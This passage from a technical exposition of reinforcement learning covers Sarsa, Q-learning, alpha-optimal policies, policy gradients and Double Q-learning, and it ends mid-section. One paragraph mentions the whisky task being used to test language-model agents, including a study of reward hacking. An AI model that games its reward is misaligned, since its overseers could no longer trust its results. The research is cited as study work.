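|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 19.48 | 23.28 | 26.86 | 16.90 | 30.95 |
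| Sarsa, 10% exploration | 13.04 | 13.95 | 18.90 | 8.93 | 22.47 |
| Sarsa, 20% exploration | 9.27 | 7.90 | 14.80 | 4.43 | 18.09 |

Every value falls as exploration increases. With 20% exploration, the value of going right from the start is 10.2 lower than under Q-learning, and the value of going up is 15.4 lower. Going up loses more value because it leads to s2, where random moves are dangerous. Linear interpolation between the two Sarsa rows suggests that the two choices have equal value at about 14% exploration.

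In s2, the careful move is better by about 10 in all three rows. Exploration affects whether the agent should go to s2, but not what it should do once there. Sarsa's caution also depends on the exploration rate the designer chooses. At 10% exploration, Sarsa still goes up, as Q-learning does, even though its estimate for that move is 9.3 lower than Q-learning's.

Even when exploration changes which action is better, choosing the wrong one may lose little. In the three-state example from Singh and colleagues, choosing r because it has the higher Q* value would lose only 0.2 when half of all actions are exploratory. On the ledge at ε = 0.1, however, the wrong choice loses 19.1 per trip. Singh and colleagues built their example to show that such a change is possible, and they note that the difference can be larger in other environments.

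### When exploration fades

As long as ε stays fixed, Sarsa cannot reach Q*, because its targets keep including the results of random actions. Singh and colleagues proved that Sarsa's estimates converge to Q*, and its behaviour to an optimal policy, if the agent tries each action infinitely often in every state it keeps visiting and its choices become greedy in the limit. They call such a policy GLIE, for "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration". The theorem also requires values stored in a table, suitably shrinking step sizes and rewards with finite variance.

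The proof treats Sarsa as Q-learning with a disturbance added to the target:

```
Sarsa target = r + γ max_b Q(s′,b)  +  γ [ Q(s′,a′) − max_b Q(s′,b) ]
```

The first part is Q-learning's target. On average, updating towards it shrinks the largest error in the table by at least a factor of γ, which is why Q-learning converges. The second part is zero when the next action is greedy and negative when a worse action follows. For the robot's transition, it averages −0.92 at ε = 0.1 and stays at that value as long as ε and the estimates don't change. If exploration fades, this average shrinks towards zero and eventually becomes too small to keep the estimates away from Q*.

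Rare random actions could still cause large disturbances if some estimates kept falling without limit. Singh and colleagues rule this out by comparing Sarsa with two hypothetical learners that update the same entries in the same order. One uses the maximum of the next state's estimates and the other the minimum. Sarsa's estimates always lie between theirs, and because both learners converge, Sarsa's estimates stay bounded.

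An exploration rate of ε = c/n(s) satisfies the conditions, where n(s) is the number of visits to state s so far and c is a constant between 0 and 1. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the agent keeps making random choices indefinitely. With c/n(s)², the rate also goes to zero, but the sum of the rates is finite, so the agent may stop trying an action before it has learned the action's value. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives epsilon-greedy exploration with ε tending to zero as an example of a GLIE policy, but this is correct only if ε shrinks slowly enough.

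Even under the permitted schedule, the robot explores very little over any realistic period. With c = 0.5, a robot that visits a tile a million times makes only about seven random draws there, fewer than two per direction. The theorem guarantees where the estimates end up, but not that they get there in a useful time. Nanda and Chen note that the existing finite-time bounds for Sarsa do not solve this problem, because they do not ensure convergence to Q*.

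Counting visits separately for each state can also make the robot explore most where random actions do most harm. Once Sarsa has taught the robot to avoid the ledge, the robot rarely goes there, so the visit counts on the ledge stay low and the exploration rate stays high. With c = 0.5, a ledge tile with 10 visits still has ε = 0.05, while ε at the fork may already be close to zero. Sarsa's low value for the ledge is accurate as long as ε there stays high. Lowering it takes more trips along the ledge, during which the robot may fall.

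Q-learning with a GLIE policy also reaches both Q* and optimal behaviour. The two rules therefore agree in the limit, and the choice between them matters before they converge or when the agent never stops exploring.

### When exploration continues

Some agents need to keep exploring because their surroundings change. People may move furniture into the corridor or put a railing along the ledge. Singh and colleagues also studied this case, for policies that choose actions by rank. The agent sorts the actions by estimated value and takes the first with probability T(1), the second with probability T(2), and so on, with probabilities that never increase down the ranking.

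Epsilon-greedy exploration with fixed ε is one example of a rank-based policy, because it gives the top-ranked action a high probability and each of the others the same low probability. Softmax exploration with a fixed temperature is not rank-based, because its probabilities also depend on how far apart the estimates are.

Sarsa's estimates under a rank-based policy converge to a Q-function, written Q̄, that satisfies its own Bellman equation:

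```
Q̄(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) Σ_i T(i) × [ i-th largest value of Q̄(s′,·) ]
```

The definition has only one solution, even though the values depend on the ranking and the ranking depends on the values, so the ledge cannot rank first in one solution and the detour in another. If no entry in a list changes by more than some amount, the i-th largest entry cannot change by more than that amount either, even if the order changes. The same holds for a weighted average of the ranked entries. Multiplying by γ then shrinks any difference between two candidate solutions, so they must be the same.

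Singh and colleagues also proved that ranking actions by Q̄ gives the best policy available to an agent that must use those probabilities. They set up an alternative decision process, related to the surrogate process in the next section, in which each action is a complete ranking of the original actions. Four directions, for example, give 24 rankings. The best ranking gives the highest probability to the most valuable action, the next highest to the second most valuable, and so on, which is what the agent already does. In the ledge example with ε = 0.1, the best such policy takes the detour. Ranking actions by Q* gives the ledge route, so Q-learning does not generally find the best policy under this restriction.

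This theorem gives the clearest reason to use Sarsa, because it shows that Sarsa finds the best behaviour possible at a fixed level of exploration, as well as a correct value for whatever the agent is doing. But the proof needs step sizes that shrink to zero, and Singh and colleagues call this approach "somewhat self-contradictory" because, in the limit, the agent still explores but can no longer learn from what it finds. If α = 1/n and the railing goes up after 10,000 updates of an entry, the next observation moves that entry by only a ten-thousandth of the error. A constant step size would let the robot adapt, but the estimates would keep fluctuating and the theorem would no longer apply. Expected Sarsa reduces the fluctuation but usually doesn't eliminate it, because the environment usually has some randomness too.

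### Beyond tables

Most practical systems estimate values with a function that has fewer adjustable weights than there are states. In linear approximation, the simplest case, each value is a weighted sum of features such as the distance to the dock and the distance to the edge, so changing a weight to correct one estimate changes many others.

This is a problem for epsilon-greedy Sarsa because a tiny change in the weights can swap the ranking of two actions and abruptly change where the agent goes. The new route produces different data, which may move the weights back and restore the old ranking. On the ledge, the robot would alternate between the two routes without settling on either. *Implicit Q-Learning and SARSA* credits Geoffrey Gordon with showing that Sarsa can "chatter" in this way and fail to converge.

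Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro proved in 2008 that linear Sarsa converges if the policy changes smoothly, and slowly enough, as the weights change. Their paper, *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, also explains why this result does not lead to Q*. To approximate Q*, exploration has to fade, and a nearly greedy policy changes sharply with the weights. For softmax exploration with two actions and temperature τ, the action probabilities change at a rate of at most 1/(4τ) as one estimate changes. At τ = 4, raising one estimate by 0.1 changes the probabilities by less than one percentage point. At τ = 0.1, the same increase can change them by almost 25 percentage points. Fading exploration, which tabular Sarsa needs to reach Q*, therefore breaks the condition that guarantees convergence for linear Sarsa.

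Later work has mostly kept the smoothness condition or changed the algorithm. *Convergence Guarantees for Federated SARSA with Local Training and Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) traces this history, including a 2002 convergence proof by Perkins and Precup for a variant that makes many value updates between policy changes, which gives the estimates time to settle. In federated Sarsa, several agents learn separately and combine their results. A 2024 analysis found that when the agents differ, the shared estimates generally converge only to a region around the solution, whose size depends on those differences. For example, a robot in a building with no stairs could contribute to values that another robot uses beside a staircase.

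None of these guarantees covers the large neural networks that current systems use, so the evidence there is experimental.

### The whisky experiment

In the whisky task, only the Q-learning agent drank. The task is a useful test with neural networks because Leike and colleagues changed only the Rainbow agent's update rule, replacing it with Sarsa's. They fixed ε at 0.2 before the drink, so both agents were already exploring when they approached the flask.

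With four directions, the drink cuts the probability of the greedy action from 85% to 32.5%. Ignoring walls, a sober agent gets 0.8 tiles closer to the gold per step on average, and a drunk one gets 0.1 tiles closer. With four tiles left, the sober agent needs about 5 steps and the drunk one about 40. The extra steps therefore reduce the return by about 35, seven times the reward the drink brings.

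The network's input includes whether the agent has drunk the whisky, so the network can learn separate values for the same tile before and after drinking. Under Sarsa, the long, erratic walks that follow the drink lower the values after it, which in turn lowers the value of moving onto the flask. Without this input, the network would have to use one estimate for both conditions, and it would be harder to learn how much drinking reduces the return.

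Rainbow learns from a memory of its latest 10,000 transitions, so some of the next actions in Sarsa's targets come from slightly older policies. This probably matters little here, because the exploration rates are fixed and old transitions contain about the right amount of randomness. If ε decayed during training, old transitions would contain too much. The published curves also leave out the worst quarter of each agent's 20 training runs, so they would not show an occasional failed Sarsa run.

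Langlois and Everitt used a grid only four tiles wide and two high to make training easier. Random moves hinder the agent less in such a small grid, which weakens the test, so they biased the drunken moves away from the goal. In their version, the whisky mixes random actions into whatever policy the agent supplies, instead of raising the agent's exploration rate.

Researchers have since given the task to language-model agents. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the instructions describe the whisky only as an "item" worth 5 points and do not mention random moves, so the agent must discover the danger from experience. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) also includes the task. These experiments test whether an agent can recognise that an action will impair its later behaviour, a broader ability than learning values with Sarsa's update.

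Leike and colleagues asked whether an off-policy method could be as robust to the whisky as Sarsa. Expected Sarsa could be, but only if it averages over the probabilities with which the agent actually acts. If the designer sets ε = 0.2 for every tile, the estimates after the drink will be for an agent that explores only 20% of the time, and the whisky will again appear to add 5 points with no downside. Sarsa doesn't have to be given the new exploration rate, because its targets use the actions the drunk agent took.

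## The best policy for an agent that keeps exploring

Sarsa becomes cautious as a by-product of estimating the value of what the agent does. A designer can also aim at caution directly, by looking for the best policy available to an agent that must spend a fixed share of its actions exploring. Shani and colleagues studied this problem in 2019. Their agent has an exploratory policy π₀, which never changes, and a policy π that it is free to choose. At each step it follows π with probability 1 − α and π₀ with probability α. The **α-optimal policy** is the choice of π that gives this mixture the highest expected return:

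```
mix(π) = (1 − α) π + α π₀

π*_α   = the policy π with the highest V^mix(π)
```

(Shani and colleagues use α for the share of exploration and η, eta, for the step size, which many other authors call α.)

If π₀ is uniform and α = ε, the mixture is epsilon-greedy exploration, and the α-optimal policy is the one Sarsa reaches in the limit at that fixed ε. But π₀ can be any policy, such as a hand-written controller that tries new routes and never goes within two tiles of an edge. Singh and colleagues' Sarsa theorem covers agents that choose actions by rank, whereas this definition also covers exploration that favours particular actions whatever their rank. The share α can also vary from state to state. The ledge robot picks its route without randomness, so α is 0 at the fork and 0.1 everywhere else.

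### Moving exploration into the environment

Gusts of wind on the ledge could stand in for uniform random moves, and Shani and colleagues extend this idea to any exploratory policy. They build a **surrogate decision process** with the same states, actions and discount factor as the original, but with the exploration already mixed into its rewards and transitions:

```
r_α(s,a)     = (1 − α) r(s,a)     + α Σ_b π₀(b|s) r(s,b)

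P_α(s′|s,a)  = (1 − α) P(s′|s,a)  + α Σ_b π₀(b|s) P(s′|s,b)
```

Following π without exploring in the surrogate process gives the same value in every state as following mix(π) in the original. The optimal policy of the surrogate process is therefore the α-optimal policy of the original. Because the surrogate is an ordinary Markov decision process, a deterministic α-optimal policy exists, and any standard method can find it. A designer with a map of the corridor can compute r_α and P_α and give them to the same solver that would otherwise compute Q*.

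Exploration contributes the same amount to a state's value whatever the agent chooses there. So when an α-optimal agent compares actions, it can ignore the chance that exploration will override its choice. It picks the action that would be best if carried out, given that exploration resumes at the next step. This is why the robot steps forward on a ledge tile under both Q* and the α-optimal policy, and the two differ only at the fork.

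*STORI* (2025), a benchmark for unpredictable environments, treats the same kind of mixture as a property of the environment. The agent's intended action takes effect with probability 1 − α, and otherwise an action drawn from a fixed distribution replaces it. An optimal policy for such an environment is an α-optimal policy for the version without noise.

### Chosen and executed actions

On every step, the agent first chooses an action, and then exploration may replace it before anything happens. One can define a Q-function for either action. Shani and colleagues call the two approaches Expected and Surrogate. In the Expected approach, q(s, a) is the value of executing a and then continuing with the mixture. In the Surrogate approach, q_α(s, a) is the value of choosing a when exploration may override it immediately. The two are related by a simple formula:

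```
q_α(s,a) = (1 − α) q(s,a) + α Σ_b π₀(b|s) q(s,b)
```

The sum on the right has the same value for every action a. Both Q-functions therefore rank the actions in the same order, although the differences between actions are smaller by a factor of 1 − α in the Surrogate version. On the tile beside the stairs from the earlier examples, with uniform exploration and α = 0.1, the values are:

| Direction | Value if executed | Value if chosen |
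|---|---|---|
| East | 10 | 8.975 |
| North | 6 | 5.375 |
| West | 3 | 2.675 |
| South | −20 | −18.025 |

Each Q-function needs its own update:

```
Expected:   move q(s, executed action) towards
            r + γ [ (1 − α) max_b q(s′,b) + α Σ_b π₀(b|s′) q(s′,b) ]

Surrogate:  move q_α(s, chosen action) towards
            r + γ max_b q_α(s′,b)
```

John proposed the Expected update in 1994, and it matches Expected Sarsa with a fixed exploration rate. The Surrogate update is Q-learning, except that it records a different action. It can use a plain maximum because q_α already accounts for the chance of an override.

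Suppose the robot chooses east, but a random draw sends it south over the top stair, for a reward of −20. The Expected update applies to the entry for south, which is already −20, so nothing changes. As in Expected Sarsa, the danger lowers the values of earlier moves instead. The Surrogate update applies to the entry for east. With η = 0.25, that entry drops from 8.975 to 1.73, then recovers over later visits, since the robot usually moves east as chosen. The Surrogate target is therefore noisy in the same way as Sarsa's.

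This simple Surrogate rule also has a gap in its theory. The chosen action is always the greedy one, so an action whose entry starts too low may never be chosen, and its entry may never change, even though the robot sometimes executes it while exploring. Shani and colleagues could not prove that the rule converges. Their full version keeps a table for each Q-function and uses each step to update every action's entry in q_α:

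- If the robot explored, the outcome would have been the same whatever it had chosen. All the entries for that state move towards the observed outcome.
- If it did not explore, the chosen action's entry moves towards the observed outcome, and every other entry moves towards that action's value in the q table.

The algorithm thus updates the value of an action the robot never chooses towards q(s, a) a fraction 1 − α of the time, and towards the result of exploring the rest of the time. On average, this gives the formula above. Shani and colleagues proved that this version and the Expected rule both converge with probability 1 if step sizes shrink suitably and the agent executes every action in every state infinitely often.

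### Bias and sensitivity to errors

Real agents work with imperfect estimates. Suppose the agent's estimate of the surrogate process's optimal value is wrong by at most δ in any state, and the agent acts greedily on it while exploring at rate α. Let L be the largest value of L(s), the loss from acting once according to π₀ and optimally afterwards. Shani and colleagues proved that in every state the agent's value falls short of V* by at most:

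```
α L / (1 − γ)   +   2 (1 − α) γ δ / (1 − γ)
```

The term containing L is the bias, which remains even if the estimates are perfect. An agent that followed the optimal policy and explored at rate α would lose at most αL per step on average. The discount weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), so its average discounted loss would total at most αL/(1 − γ). The α-optimal agent does at least as well.

The part containing δ measures sensitivity to errors. For a greedy agent that never explores, the standard bound is 2γδ/(1 − γ). Exploration multiplies this bound by 1 − α because bad estimates do no harm on steps when π₀ picks the action.

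More exploration therefore raises the bias and lowers the sensitivity, but the two effects are rarely of similar size. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 1, the bound is 18 for an agent that doesn't explore. At α = 0.1, the sensitivity part is 16.2 and the bias part equals L, so the total is below 18 only if L is below 1.8. In general, raising α lowers the bound only when L is less than 2γδ, or roughly when the worst exploratory action loses less than twice the estimation error. Next to a drop where L is 25, the estimates would have to be wrong by almost 14 before exploration improved the guarantee, so reduced sensitivity is a weak reason to explore near danger.

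The bound also does not show whether an exploring agent should use α-optimal values or Q*. With exact values, the α-optimal policy is at least as good, because it is defined as the best policy for that amount of exploration. With inexact values, the better choice depends on which Q-function the agent can learn more accurately. Shani and colleagues argue that α-optimal values can be easier to learn, and their maze experiment supports this, but they say they have not proved it.

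If the exploration rate varies between states, the largest value of α(s)L(s) replaces αL in the bias, which gives a designer some guidance on where to explore. A random action loses 1.5 on average on the open floor of the earlier example and 24.75 on the last ledge tile. Exploring at a rate of 0.3 on the floor therefore gives the same α(s)L(s) as exploring at about 0.018 on that tile. To use this, the designer must know roughly where the dangerous places are before the robot has learned anything.

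Lowering the discount factor is another common way to replace a hard problem with an easier one, because it shortens the agent's planning horizon. Shani and colleagues point out that the resulting bias depends on more than local properties of the environment, which makes it harder to estimate in advance. A policy optimal for the lower discount factor may also perform worse under the original one. Shani and colleagues ruled out the corresponding problem for α-optimal policies.

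### Switching exploration off afterwards

If an agent that has learned an α-optimal policy then explores less, it performs at least as well in every state. In the surrogate process, a state's value is a weighted average of the value of the agent's own choice and the value of exploring. The agent's own choice is the best action available, so it is worth at least as much as exploring. Moving weight from exploration to that choice therefore cannot lower the value, whether the agent does so on one step or on every later step too. Shani and colleagues prove that the value strictly improves in at least one state unless π₀ is optimal.

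Not every policy has this property. A half-trained robot might reach a tile where its greedy action is to push against a wall. While it explores, a random move eventually takes it off that tile, but with exploration off it keeps pushing against the wall indefinitely.

The guarantee is relative to the agent's own earlier performance, not to the best possible policy. A robot that has learned to take the detour keeps taking it after exploration stops. It must relearn with a lower α to switch to the ledge route, which is two steps shorter.

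The best performance can also occur at an exploration rate between α and zero. In an example from Shani and colleagues' appendix, the agent chooses between two actions at the start. Action 1 leads to a state that is always worth 0.8. Action 2, which π₀ always takes, leads to a state worth 1 minus the exploration rate. At α = 0.25 the second state is worth only 0.75, so the α-optimal policy takes action 1, and the mixture earns 0.7875 before discounting. If the agent keeps this policy but explores at a rate of 0.1, the second state is worth 0.9. Action 2 is now the better choice, but the agent takes it only when exploring, which raises its average to 0.81. With no exploration it earns 0.8. These results are consistent with the theorem, since both lower rates earn more than 0.7875.

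With Gaussian noise, switching exploration off can lower the agent's reward. Shani and colleagues define the σ-optimal policy as the one whose intended actions give the highest return when noise with standard deviation σ is added to each of them. Their counterexample has a single state and a reward with two peaks, at actions −1 and +1. If σ = 1, the best intended action is 0, because the noise spreads the executed actions over both peaks, and the expected reward is about 0.233. Without noise, the same policy always executes 0, in the dip between the peaks, and earns about 0.208. Either −1 or +1 would earn about 0.287.

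The difference comes from how often the agent carries out its intended action. In an α-mixture, it does so with probability at least 1 − α, so a bad choice would lower the return. Under Gaussian noise, the agent almost never executes the exact action it intended, so a σ-optimal action can be bad itself if the actions around it are good. For example, a robot steering around a pillar might aim straight at it if the noise were large enough to carry the robot past on one side or the other.

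Shani and colleagues also give a bound for Gaussian noise, in which the bias grows in proportion to σ. The bound holds only when rewards and transitions change gradually with the action. A small change in steering angle can decide whether the robot falls when it is beside a drop, so the bound is likely to be very loose there.

### A maze with a narrow passage

To test these ideas in a tabular setting, Shani and colleagues modified the cliff-walking grid to create T-Cliff-Walking. They added a barrier that divides the grid into two halves joined by a narrow passage. The agent starts at the bottom left and must reach the bottom right. Reaching the goal earns +1, falling off the cliff earns −1, and either one ends the episode. The first three tiles above the cliff on the starting side give a very small reward. They ran each algorithm 2,000 times with γ = 0.99.

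All the algorithms did badly with an exploration rate (α) of 0.1 because the agent rarely found the passage, so the researchers raised the rate to 0.3. The Expected and Surrogate agents' values then improved faster than Q-learning's, and these agents learned sooner which areas to avoid. But at this rate, crossing is too dangerous to be worthwhile. The α-optimal policy stays on the left side and collects the small rewards, so an agent that learns it perfectly never goes to the goal on purpose.

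Shani and colleagues then lowered the exploration rate to 0.1 in the passage and the two states around it, and kept it at 0.3 everywhere else. With four directions, this reduces the chance of a random move in any given direction there from 7.5% to 2.5% per step. The change reduced the bias and improved the Expected and Surrogate agents' performance. It did not help Q-learning, whose target values don't depend on the exploration rate. The researchers chose these three states because they already knew that L(s) is high near the barrier. An agent in an unfamiliar building would have to find such places on its own, which the experiment did not test.

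### Atari games and simulated robots

The neural-network experiments compare standard algorithms with versions that change only the update. The Atari baseline was Double DQN, a neural-network form of Q-learning designed to reduce overestimation of values. Shani and colleagues chose five games in which one wrong action can end the episode, so the results do not represent Atari games in general. They trained the agents with ε = 0.01 and tested them with ε = 0.001.

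| Game | Training: baseline | Training: Expected | Training: Surrogate | Test: baseline | Test: Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 350 | 356 | 357 | 402 | 392 |
| Fishing Derby | −45 | −35 | −8 | −37 | −3 |
| Frostbite | 1191 | 794 | 1908 | 1720 | 2686 |
| Q*bert | 13221 | 13431 | 14240 | 15627 | 16082 |
| Riverraid | 8602 | 8811 | 11476 | 9049 | 12846 |

The Surrogate agent's training reward was 33% above the baseline on Riverraid and 60% above it on Frostbite. On Breakout, it gained only 2% in training and did slightly worse than the baseline in the test. On Q*bert, the 90% confidence intervals overlap in the test. The Expected agent never did much better than the baseline, and on Frostbite its training reward was a third lower than the baseline's.

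Caution alone does not easily explain this difference between the two variants, because in theory they rank actions identically. The Surrogate agent stored the chosen action in its memory instead of the executed one, which at ε = 0.01 affects at most about one transition in a hundred. Some of its advantage may come from how the network learns from those few altered records, not from a more cautious policy. The published results do not separate these explanations.

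Shani and colleagues tested continuous actions on six tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which jointed bodies learn to run, hop or balance. The baseline was DDPG, which trains one network to choose an action and another to estimate its value, and adds exploration noise outside both networks. All agents trained with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.2 but acted without noise in the test. The results are averages over ten runs.

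| Task | Training: baseline | Training: Expected | Training: Surrogate | Test: baseline | Test: Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 809 | 1013 | 993 | 1611 | 1754 |
| HalfCheetah | 2255 | 2634 | 3848 | 2729 | 4579 |
| Hopper | 1864 | 1866 | 2566 | 3099 | 3037 |
| Humanoid | 1281 | 1416 | 1703 | 1688 | 2154 |
| Inverted pendulum | 694 | 882 | 998 | 999 | 1000 |
| Walker | 1722 | 2144 | 2587 | 3031 | 3501 |

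In training, with exploration noise on, the Surrogate agent beat the baseline on all six tasks by more than the reported margins of error. Without noise, its lead exceeded those margins only on HalfCheetah. The results on Hopper and the inverted pendulum fit the theory best. On both, the baseline's policies worked about as well as the Surrogate agent's without noise, but much less well with it. If a designer only cares about performance after training, the results on these two tasks give no reason to change the update.

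The agents improved when the noise stopped, although improvement is not guaranteed in the Gaussian case. The baselines also improved in all six tasks and all five games, so these results cannot show that the improvement theorem for α-optimal policies explains the agents' gains.

### Policy gradients and their own randomness

Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy directly instead of deriving it from a table of values. The policy is a function with parameters θ (theta) that gives a probability for each action, and the agent samples its actions from those probabilities. The algorithm changes θ in whatever direction raises J(θ), the expected return of the agent acting in this way. The gradient is:

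```
∇J(θ) = E_π [ Σ_t γᵗ ∇ log π_θ(a_t|s_t) Q^π(s_t,a_t) ]
```

The formula uses Q^π, the value of the randomised policy itself, and has no maximum over actions. Falls caused by sampled actions lower the return that the algorithm optimises, so these methods account for their own randomness.

Suppose the ledge robot takes the ledge with probability p, and each step on the ledge includes the usual 10% exploration. Its expected cost per trip is 31.1p + 12(1 − p), so lowering p by 0.1 reduces the expected cost by 1.91. Gradient descent steadily lowers p, and the robot ends up on the detour, as it would with Sarsa.

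If the robot can also learn how random to be on the ledge, it can improve by exploring less there, because the ledge is the better route once its exploration rate there is low enough. Which route it learns depends on whether p or that exploration rate falls faster. If p falls quickly, the robot soon gets almost no experience on the ledge from which to learn steadier movement, and it may keep taking the detour permanently.

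A policy-gradient method accounts for exploration only if the randomness is part of the policy it optimizes. The policy-gradient method DDPG computes the gradient for a deterministic policy and adds noise afterwards, so Shani and colleagues had to modify it.

Many engineers train a randomised policy and then use it without the noise. Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024) analyse this practice in *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* for noise of a fixed size, where the training objective is essentially the σ-optimal one. With little noise, that objective is close to the return of the noiseless policy, but learning is slow and can get stuck. Adding noise makes learning easier but moves the objective further from that return. Their guarantees assume that rewards and transitions vary smoothly with the action, and that the objective's shape lets gradient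 steps reach the best policy.

Montenegro and colleagues also compare adding noise to each action with adding it to the policy's parameters once per episode. With parameter noise, a robot follows one slightly altered policy for the whole trip. Its risk on the ledge would depend on whether that policy ever steps off, rather than on a new random draw at every tile.

*Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) tests the same practice on tasks with a cost limit. The researchers trained policies at several fixed noise levels and then set the noise to zero. When the noise was added to actions, the noisy and noise-free policies differed more in performance and cost as the noise level σ increased. Meeting the limit during training is therefore a less reliable guide to an agent's later behaviour when the training noise is large.

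### Choosing how much to explore

Two papers from 2025 extend the surrogate process by letting the agent choose a probability distribution as its action, from which the environment draws the action to execute. Todorov (2025), in *Equivalence of stochastic and deterministic policy gradients*, proves that any decision process with a randomised policy is equivalent to one of this kind with a deterministic policy. The state values and policy gradients are the same in both, but the Q-functions differ, as they do between the Expected and Surrogate approaches. Todorov suggests that algorithms learn state values instead, to avoid having to choose between the two Q-functions. The paper is theoretical and does not test this.

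He, Mahmood and White (2025) build a learning algorithm on the same idea in *Distributions as Actions*. They prove that the value of choosing a distribution is the average value of the actions drawn from it, which generalises the relation between q_α and q. Their agent can use the action it executed to learn about distributions it did not choose, much as the full Surrogate algorithm updates every entry after an exploratory step. Learning this way generally improved its results. Across 20 continuous-control tasks, with ten runs each, the algorithm beat TD3, a successor to DDPG, on more tasks than it lost. On simpler games with discrete actions, it performed about as well as DQN, the original neural-network form of Q-learning.

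These tests measured reward on standard tasks, not accidents during exploration. In principle, an agent of this kind could act almost without randomness on the ledge and explore freely on the open floor without a designer setting α(s) by hand, which an α-optimal agent cannot do. But reward alone gives it no lasting reason to explore anywhere, since some deterministic policy is always optimal. He and colleagues suggest adding a bonus for randomness, which the agent would weigh against the harm a random action could do in each state.

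## Soft updates and values tied to a reference policy

Early in learning, an agent has only rough estimates of Q*, and the maximum in Q-learning's target makes them too high on average, by amounts that vary across states and actions. This bias is a separate problem from exploration risk. One remedy is to replace the maximum with a smoother function, which also kept an off-policy learner away from the edge in a cliff-walking experiment.

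### Why the maximum of noisy estimates is too high

Suppose two actions are both worth 10, and the agent's estimate of each is off by 1, up or down with equal probability. Each estimate is correct on average. But the larger of the two is 11 in three cases out of four and 9 in the fourth, so it averages 10.5. Q-learning takes the larger estimate as the value of the state and passes the extra 0.5 back to the action that led there.

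Taking the highest of several noisy action-value estimates overestimates the true value on average, and the excess grows with the number of actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) shows that with m equally good actions and independent errors spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average excess is (m − 1)/(m + 1), or 0.33 for two actions and 0.6 for four. The errors can come from random rewards, too little data or a neural network that cannot fit every value.

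Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015) point out in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* that when one action is truly better than another, noise matters most if the gap between their values is about as large as the noise. If the gap is much larger, the agent rarely confuses the two actions, and if it is much smaller, choosing the wrong one loses little. But a clearly worse action can still rank first if it leads to a region where the estimates are far too high.

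The excess can change the ranking of actions because it differs between the ledge and the detour. Suppose each entry has its own error between −1 and 1, in addition to the error it inherits from the next tile. Three actions are equally good on each ledge tile, so the maximum there is 0.5 too high on average. Four are equally good on each detour tile, where the average excess is 0.6. Over 10 and 12 steps these add up to 5 and 7.2, so the estimates at the fork average −5 for the ledge and −4.8 for the detour. The error happens to favour the safe route here, but noise on the ledge alone would make the ledge look better than it is.

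More data reduces the excess slowly. *ADDQ* (Döring, Wille and colleagues, 2025) derives a lower bound on the excess for a state with k equally good actions whose rewards have standard deviation σ. After N tries of each action, the excess is at least proportional to σ√(ln k)/√N, so halving the bound takes four times as much data.

The excess can also compound. In *Double Q-learning* (2010), van Hasselt tested an agent at a roulette table with 170 possible bets and the option to walk away. A $1 bet loses about 5 cents on average, and walking away is worth $0. After 100,000 rounds, each of which updated every action once, Q-learning with step size 1/n valued every bet between $22.63 and $22.67. Every bet leads back to the same table, so overestimating the maximum value there raises the value of every bet, which raises the next maximum. With the discount factor of 0.95, a steady excess of $1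 in the maximum would add $19 to the value of every bet.

### Double Q-learning

Van Hasselt's remedy keeps two tables, A and B, and tosses a coin to decide which to update. To update A, the algorithm finds the best next action according to A but takes its value from B:

```
A(s,a) ← A(s,a) + α [ r + γ B(s′,b*) − A(s,a) ]      b* = the best action in s′ according to A
```

In this section, α is again the step size. The two tables learn from different experience, so an action whose value is too high in A is not especially likely to have too high a value in B. In the example with two actions worth 10, B's value for the action with the highest value in A averages exactly 10.

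The method can also underestimate. If the two actions are worth 10 and 9, with the same errors of 1 in either direction, A picks the worse action a quarter of the time. B's value for A's choice therefore averages 9.75, below the true maximum of 10, while the ordinary maximum averages 10.25.

Double DQN, the baseline in Shani and colleagues' Atari experiments, uses an older copy of the same network in place of a second table, so the two networks' errors stay closely related. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) instead trains two value functions, each using the other's estimates in its target. The resulting agent beat Double DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games and overestimated less on 42. A variant with two entirely separate networks reduced overestimation further, often to the point of underestimating, but scored lower overall than the version with shared layers.

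Double Q-learning also converges to Q*, so an exploring robot that used it would still settle on the ledge.

*Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) reviews other remedies, including averaging several estimates and using a softmax operator, which gives some weight to every action and most to the best ones. Fox and colleagues' G-learning uses a related soft operator and changes more than the estimation error.

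### A charge for departing from a random policy

In G-learning, the designer first chooses a **reference policy** ρ (rho), which is usually uniform over the actions. The agent then pays a charge whenever its target policy π differs from ρ:

```
charge in state s = (1/β) Σ_a π(a|s) ln( π(a|s) / ρ(a|s) )
```

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With four actions and a uniform ρ, it is zero for a uniform policy, ln(4/3) ≈ 0.288 for a policy that excludes one action and picks evenly among the rest, and ln 4 ≈ 1.386 for a policy that always picks the same action. A higher β (beta) makes the penalty for this divergence smaller, so the agent can favor the best actions more strongly.

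Let G(s, a) be the value of an action when the agent pays these charges at every later step. (Fox and colleagues write the method in terms of costs to minimise. The formulas here use rewards, to match the rest of the text.) The best policy in a state maximises the average of G minus the charge. To find it, define:

```
Z(s)    = Σ_b ρ(b|s) exp( β G(s,b) )

π*(a|s) = ρ(a|s) exp( β G(s,a) ) / Z(s)
```

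Taking logarithms of the second line gives ln ρ = ln π* − βG + ln Z. Substituting this into the quantity to maximise gives:

```
Σ_a π G − (1/β) Σ_a π ln(π/ρ)  =  (1/β) ln Z(s) − (1/β) Σ_a π ln(π/π*)
```

The last sum is the divergence between π and π*, which is zero if they are equal and positive otherwise. The best choice is therefore π = π*, and the value of the state is (1/β) ln Z(s), a function known as a log-sum-exp. G-learning puts it where Q-learning has the maximum:

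```
G(s,a) ← G(s,a) + α [ r + (γ/β) ln Σ_b ρ(b|s′) exp( β G(s′,b) ) − G(s,a) ]
```

On the tile beside the stairs from earlier examples, where the four actions are worth 10, 6, 3 and −20, the soft value and the policy depend on β as follows:

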